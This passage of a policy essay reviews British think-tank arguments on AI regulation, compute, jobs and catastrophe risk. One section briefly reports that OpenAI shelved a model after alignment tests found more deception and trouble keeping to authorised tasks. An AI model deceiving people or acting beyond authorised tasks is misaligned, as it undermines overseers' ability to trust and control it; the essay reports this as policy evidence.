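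Prizes fit free-market thinking more easily, because the sponsor pays only for results. The paper's Great British AI Prizes would reward progress on questions such as how models work internally, and private donors might provide the initial funding. Axiotes and Bolland cited an estimate that 300 people worldwide worked on alignment, compared with 100,000 who worked on making AI more capable. But a prize does not pay researchers while they work, so it may attract fewer newcomers than a grant.

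Other parts of the paper apply the institute's familiar policies to AI. Axiotes and Bolland thought the 25 per cent corporation tax rate was too high to attract AI companies, and compared it with Ireland's 12.5 per cent. They wanted to build on about 1 per cent of the green belt, the protected land around cities, so that researchers could afford to live in Britain. Lab space was also scarce. In Cambridge there was demand for 1.2 million square feet and none was available. These may be good policies, but the case for them hardly depends on AI.

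The British Compute Reserve is a more surprising proposal from a free-market institute. The government would spend £1 billion over five years, and up to £10 billion if demand required, buying computing capacity from private companies. It would offer this capacity at a discount to departments, researchers and non-profit organisations. Axiotes and Bolland were willing to spend more public money on AI than Onward wanted for GB GPT, but they were sceptical of a state-owned language model, which they thought would be out of date by the time it was ready and might crowd out private firms.

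### The authors' ties to AI safety groups

Axiotes, a former director of communications at the Adam Smith Institute, ran strategic communications at Conjecture, a British AI safety company, when the paper appeared. The paper discloses this and includes Conjecture in a list of "brilliant" British AI firms. Bolland, a former research assistant at the institute, was a first-year undergraduate at Oxford. Ali Merali was a fellow of Forethought and had done research at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Both organisations study the long-term dangers of advanced AI.

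These ties are a good reason to look closely at the evidence, because Conjecture might gain influence or business if safety checks became compulsory. Both papers rely heavily on people who worry about existential risk, and neither sets out the views of researchers who think it is remote. For example, Axiotes and Bolland cited a poll in which 98 per cent of experts supported measures including outside audits, but they described those experts as leading safety researchers, the group most likely to support such measures.

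The authors' employers did not necessarily dictate the conclusions, since people already worried about AI often look for work in safety and may have held the opinion before taking the job. Neither paper names a sponsor, and Onward does not accept corporate money for research reports. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for licences and outside audits in May 2023, so the idea also had support outside safety groups. He had interests of his own, since strict rules can protect a large company from smaller rivals. The authors' sympathies probably affected their choice of experts to quote more than they affected the public-good argument, which would be just as sound if a sceptic had made it.

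### What happened to the proposals

Britain now has the state testing that both papers wanted. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its staff as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. But companies still take part voluntarily, and Parliament has not created OFFOM or made audits compulsory. There is no international inspectorate either, though Burnham wants his Manchester Compact to include independent checks on developers. In 2025 the AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which gives upfront grants instead of prizes.

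The compute proposals have had mixed results. Merali and Merali wanted public researchers to have the equivalent of 30,000 specialised AI chips by 2026. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400, although they are much faster than the chips of 2023. At the 2024 election, Labour promised to cap corporation tax at 25 per cent. This ruled out a rise but fell well short of the cut Axiotes and Bolland wanted.

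Onward's advice was quite different by August 2024. *Future Frontiers* recommended that the new Labour government keep the existing approach to regulation, which might attract companies put off by heavier rules in the United States and the European Union. This was close to light-touch regulation, only 15 months after Onward had published the case for OFFOM. The report also said that the AI Safety Institute was unlikely to lead in testing models, and suggested that it concentrate on basic research and international standards. That prediction now looks too pessimistic, given the institute's early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

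Onward still wanted Britain to build foundation models, but its main proposals were for data and compute. A "British Library for Data" would prepare public datasets for AI, including NHS records, and a scheme called AI Catalyst would help researchers get compute. The data proposal is promising because Britain has the world's third-largest pool of public data, by Onward's count, and rivals cannot simply buy a health service's records.

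Foundation models are a strange choice of speciality, however, because few parts of AI need more money. Onward argued more broadly that Britain spreads its money too thinly and should pick niches where it can lead. Onward's *Science Programme* lists the 2023 and 2024 reports alongside papers on research tax credits, patents and pension investment. Both reports came out before the models that alarmed Burnham in 2026, so they may not reflect what Onward would recommend now.

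## The case for light-touch rules: the Centre for Policy Studies, the Institute of Economic Affairs and the Adam Smith Institute

Onward's 2024 advice to keep the existing approach to regulation was close to what most free-market writers on AI had believed from the start. Their case rests on an idea that James Lawson's paper for the Adam Smith Institute, *These are the droids you're looking for* (2020), took from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat. People see the immediate effects of a law and miss the later ones. Newspapers report it when a chatbot gives somebody bad medical advice, but if a rule delays a tool that would have caught an illness, nobody knows which patients it would have helped. On this view, politicians therefore tend to be too cautious, and waiting for evidence of a specific harm before regulating corrects for this.

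The same reasoning applies to the benefits of rules, since nobody sees the accidents that a good rule prevents. But nobody defends an invention that does not exist yet, whereas officials and lawyers defend existing rules.

### Feeney on regulating uses

The Centre for Policy Studies published its case for light-touch rules on 12 October 2023, three weeks before the Bletchley summit. In *Regulating artificial intelligence*, Matthew Feeney (2023) challenged the many warnings that AI could upend economies, disrupt democratic institutions or destroy civilisations. Announcing the paper, the think tank said that "sci-fi narratives" about AI's destructive potential were popular but overblown.

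Feeney still thought AI needed some rules. He accepted that it could do harm, but wanted ministers to weigh this against very large benefits. He thought Britain should lead other countries towards regulating what people do with AI rather than the technology itself.

Deepfakes were one of his examples. Software that puts a woman's face into a pornographic video can also make an actor look younger in a film. Banning the making of such pornographic videos, rather than the software, would stop the abuse without also stopping the film work. Parliament took roughly this route in 2025, when it made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. By then, victims had waited about eight years since such videos began to spread online.

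Regulating how AI is used works less well if a single misuse could be disastrous. Britain already bans biological weapons, but the ban would not undo the harm if somebody released one with a model's help. Feeney's approach is safe only if such cases are very unlikely.

He also proposed a safety charter and prediction markets, which he hoped would make AI safer and calm the public. A charter would presumably let customers see what each company had promised. The voluntary Seoul commitments do some of this for frontier models.

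In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, £1 if an event happens by a certain date, so a price of 7p implies a chance of about 7 per cent. Traders who exaggerate or play down a danger lose money. Such a market could be a useful check on what campaigners and companies say about, for example, whether an AI-assisted attack will close a British hospital within a year. It would not work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect, so even a trader who was certain of disaster would have no reason to buy the contract. The price would stay low whatever the real danger.

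### Lesh on specific problems and Littlewood on the ratchet

In October 2023, Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Matthew Lesh, then director of public policy at the Institute of Economic Affairs, responded in a statement from the institute. He agreed with Sunak about the benefits of AI and about not rushing to regulate, but he objected to "fear mongering" and thought precautionary rules could put off foreign investors and make Britain an "AI backwater".

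Lesh accepted that Britain would need safety measures "to tackle specific problems as they arise". This wording leaves open when a problem arises. If it arises when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the government can act only after the damage. If it arises when testers discover that the model could do this, ministers could act before anyone releases it. The second reading would allow a good deal of state testing.

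He compared AI to the fire that Prometheus gave humanity, which people have always used for good and ill. Britain's history with fire supports him up to a point. Parliament made Londoners rebuild in brick and stone after the Great Fire of 1666. The rule was probably better because Parliament had seen how the flames spread, but it came only after most of the old city had burned down.

Lesh had been blunter a few months earlier, when the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction. In *Let's be honest, we shouldn't take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously*, he compared them to the Terminator telling Sarah Connor to come with him if she wants to live. In the passage reproduced in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Death by AI*, he called their proposals "regulatory diktats" and noted that ChatGPT was already helping writers and students and had diagnosed a dog's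 blood condition that vets had missed. These benefits are real, but they are not evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

Mark Littlewood, then director general of the Institute of Economic Affairs, worried less about Sunak's policy than about what would follow it. The institute's *Mark Littlewood writes in The Times* quotes his autumn 2023 prediction that Britain would start with a fairly balanced approach, then "apply a ratchet effect to become ever more risk-averse". He thought it might end up leading the world in AI regulation rather than in AI, with little or no gain in safety. The usual explanation for such a ratchet is that ministers get the blame for accidents but not for inventions that never appear, so they add rules after each scare and seldom remove any.

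The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, is a fair example of regulation expanding. It grew out of a 2019 white paper, and over four years ministers and MPs added new offences and duties, though ministers dropped the planned duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults.

For frontier models, Littlewood's prediction has so far been wrong. Three years later Britain still has no law on them, and some policy has moved the other way. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records the launch in June 2026 of AI Growth Labs, which are meant to let companies try out products under temporarily relaxed rules and are starting with legal services. Littlewood may have been right about how governments respond to scares but expected a big enough one too soon. Burnham's warning in November 2026 is the best test of the theory yet.

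### Lawson on jobs

When Lawson's paper came out in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the most common fear about AI was mass unemployment. He blamed much of this fear on the "Luddite fallacy", the assumption that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, so every job a machine takes is one fewer for people. In practice, cheaper production leaves customers with money to spend on other things, which creates work for the people who provide them.

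The forecasts Lawson reviewed varied widely. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation, while two studies with links to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the share at between 9 and 14 per cent. One of those studies gave 12 per cent for Britain, or 3 per cent when its researchers used a British skills survey. Lawson settled on 30 to 40 per cent of British work but stressed that this was not a forecast of unemployment.

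He thought the outcome depended on whether AI destroyed more jobs than it created and on how quickly workers could move. Mass unemployment requires both heavy losses and a slow labour market. If workers can move quickly, even heavy losses cause only a short disruption. If AI creates jobs but the labour market is slow, most people gain while some trades and regions suffer badly.

Lawson expected general prosperity but serious losses for some groups. Britain had more than 300,000 lorry drivers, for example, and their jobs could disappear at the same time as the taxi and delivery work they might turn to.

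His main proposal was "permissionless innovation", the principle that companies may try new things unless the law specifically stops them. An "Unleashing Artificial Intelligence Act" would make this the default, and a £5 million office would look for barriers to remove. Ministers would use bans or licences only "in the extreme". To help people who lost out, he wanted to spend £1 billion, about 0.6 per cent of the welfare department's budget, on experiments such as training vouchers. Another possibility was a negative income tax, which pays people on low incomes instead of taxing them.

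Lawson rejected taxes on robots. *Embrace AI to kickstart 4th industrial revolution*, the Adam Smith Institute's press release for the paper, argues that Britain should accept the higher output and redistribute later if necessary. Merali and Merali later proposed shifting taxes towards capital, which is close to what Lawson opposed.

Lawson's main example of slow government was driverless cars, but they are an awkward example for permissionless innovation. He complained that Britain still required a test driver and that nobody knew who would be liable for a crash. Removing old rules could not settle liability, so Parliament had to pass the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act makes a company responsible while its car drives itself and requires the government to authorise the car first. Lawson partly recognised the need for new rules, since he warned that a "regulatory vacuum" can hold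 back innovation.

Lawson's reply to the economist Daniel Susskind has held up less well. Susskind had argued in *A World Without Work* that machines would gradually take over so many tasks that too little well-paid work would be left for people. Lawson answered that this required AI to approach human ability across the board, and called belief in that a "leap of faith". That belief looks much more plausible now. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, researchers and executives warned of a transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026).

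The signatories included Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, economists whom free-market readers usually trust. Basharzad (2026), writing for an American free-market group in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, replied that people have feared new technology before. That is true, but it has no bearing on Lawson's answer to Susskind, which depended on what machines could not do.

The evidence on hiring supports him better. The Spectator Australia (2026) reports a European Central Bank study of 5,000 eurozone firms, in which companies that adopted AI were 4 per cent more likely to hire. Growing firms may be more willing to buy AI, and the comparison does not capture jobs lost at their competitors. Still, this result would be unexpected if jobs were collapsing.

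Tim Worstall has continued the argument on the Adam Smith Institute's blog. In late 2024 the Tony Blair Institute estimated that AI could displace one to three million private-sector jobs but raise unemployment by only a few hundred thousand. In *How disappointing, AI isn't going to make us all that much richer*, Worstall objected that one to three million was too few. Farming once occupied 90 per cent of the population and now occupies 2 per cent, he wrote, which is why Britain has people to staff the NHS. In *You can't plan in the face of ignorance*, he added that nobody knows what work people will want done next, and that the only way to find out is to experiment in the market.

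Worstall also cited a Nobel laureate's finding, apparently William Nordhaus's, that wages would rise by 200 per cent a year if machines did everything. In Nordhaus's model, machines never become perfect substitutes for people, so more machines make each worker more valuable. If AI could do every job better and more cheaply, the tractor would be a less reassuring example, because the horses it replaced did not move to other work.

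The paper discloses that Lawson had worked for DataRobot and WorkFusion, which sell AI and automation software. He therefore had professional reasons for optimism. He later became the institute's chairman, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Our People*. Lesh gave him many comments on the paper while head of research there, and later moved to the Institute of Economic Affairs. The agreement between the two institutes partly reflects such personal connections.

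### Is catastrophe unlikely?

Free-market writers often combine the claims that catastrophe is unlikely, that early rules do more harm than good and that regulation favours big companies, but a person can accept one and reject another. Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and takes AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. He still opposes early rules because they could lock society into a bad political order, as the podcaster Robert Wiblin explains when introducing an interview with him. By contrast, in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, Kuszynski (2023) dismissed the idea of an apocalypse but complained that the summit had neglected real-world concerns.

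Lawson's paper does little to show that catastrophe is unlikely. It mentions the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, then turns to jobs. The press release attributes fears of both apocalypse and unemployment to the Luddite fallacy, but that fallacy is a mistake about the number of jobs and has nothing to do with whether people can control a powerful machine.

Two decisions by AI companies in 2026 are better evidence. In April, Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and limited the model to selected organisations so that they could use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

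This weakens the case for alarm without removing it. A model that is no better at finding weaknesses but much better at exploiting them is still more dangerous. By June, however, Anthropic was able to put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Mythos raised a worry about what people might do with a model, whereas OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behaviour. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped a planned October release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty in keeping to authorised tasks. Nothing suggests that the model could have caused a catastrophe,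 but OpenAI's decision makes it harder to dismiss misaligned AI as science fiction.

Defenders of light-touch regulation can fairly reply that both companies held back without a law. The delay was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. But a company with less money or closer competitors might not have held back, and the public might never have heard about the tests.

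Some people who build these systems are much more worried than Feeney or Lesh. The American Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, who puts the risk of AI killing people on a catastrophic scale above 10 per cent. That is a personal judgement by somebody who chose to work on the danger. But even a tenth of that risk would be serious, so the sceptics need to show that catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

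### What early rules cost

Lesh and Littlewood both predicted that caution would reduce investment or innovation in Britain. Nobody has measured this well for AI. Britain has passed no frontier AI law, so researchers cannot compare results before and after one. The European Union's AI Act has taken effect in stages while energy prices, interest rates and the technology itself were changing, which makes its effects hard to isolate. Gibson and Tang's paper for the Social Market Foundation, a cross-party think tank, is about these difficulties (*Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

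In the most relevant British estimate, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (2026), Bellon, Deb and colleagues used a model of the economy to calculate for the International Monetary Fund that halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI skills could together raise the output gains from AI by two thirds. This supports the general free-market view that regulation can slow adoption, but the estimate combines two policies and does not measure what a law on a handful of frontier developers would cost.

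Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the European Union's data protection rules had driven about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved launches of new ones. Feeney could cite these large effects against any broad AI law. But the data protection rules applied to almost every small developer, while Labour's promised law would apply only to companies that can spend hundreds of millions of pounds on a model.

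Other obstacles are easier to see. Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid* reports that Britain approved nearly £10 billion of data centres in 2025, while companies built less than £1 billion. Part of the gap exists because construction takes time. But OpenAI's Stargate UK project in the North East is on hold, partly because of energy costs. Investors were hesitating even though Britain had no frontier AI law. A free-market critic could reasonably answer that energy and planning rules are regulation too, and that ministers should fix those rules before adding more.

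### Do rules favour the largest companies?

Many of the costs of obeying a rule are fixed. A company with 10,000 employees can easily afford a compliance team, while a company with ten may have to give up a product. An article on ConservativeHome therefore warned that rushing to regulate would stifle competition against established firms, including OpenAI. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a summary of an essay by the American economist, adds that regulators often lack the information they need and can be captured by the industry they oversee.

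Lesh's suspicion of companies that asked for rules was reasonable in May 2023, when Altman was recommending licences to Congress, but it became harder to sustain. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI and Meta objected, Anthropic gave an amended version cautious support, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Browne now accuses the heads of AI companies of obscuring the extinction risk in the hope of avoiding regulation, which is nearly the opposite of Lesh's charge.

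Both charges may be fair, because a company can welcome rules that burden its rivals and resist rules that burden itself. The design of the law therefore matters more than who asks for it. A threshold based on training costs would spare almost every start-up, though it could still protect the leaders from a challenger about to cross it. Broad duties on everyone who builds or sells AI are much more likely to have the effect Lesh feared.

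### What the three have said since

The Centre for Policy Studies, the Institute of Economic Affairs and the Adam Smith Institute have shown no clear sign of changing their views, but the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thin. Feeney, Lesh and Littlewood wrote in 2023, before the models that have alarmed ministers, and any of them might write something different now.

The Adam Smith Institute (2026) complained that the May 2026 King's Speech contained more than 35 bills and that the government wrongly blamed Britain's problems on too little legislation. The statement did not mention AI. The institute's *In The Media* lists the press articles its staff published between November 2025 and January 2026, on subjects such as planning, stamp duty and drink-driving, and none of the titles mentions AI. The institute plainly still dislikes new laws in general, and its concern about planning would help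 companies that want to build data centres.

Think tanks' positions on copyright are harder to predict from free-market principles, because letting developers train on whatever they can read fits with permissionless innovation but conflicts with the view that they should pay to use others' property. The government has struggled with the same conflict. By March 2026, when it published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, it no longer favoured the kind of opt-out exception that Merali and Merali had wanted. More than 11,500 people and organisations had responded to its consultation, according to Osborne Clarke.

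None of the three appears to have taken a prominent position on Sobel's superintelligence ban or on Labour's still-unwritten law on frontier AI. A ban seems to be the opposite of permissionless innovation, but Lawson allowed for prohibitions in extreme cases, and his institute has not yet said whether superintelligence is one.
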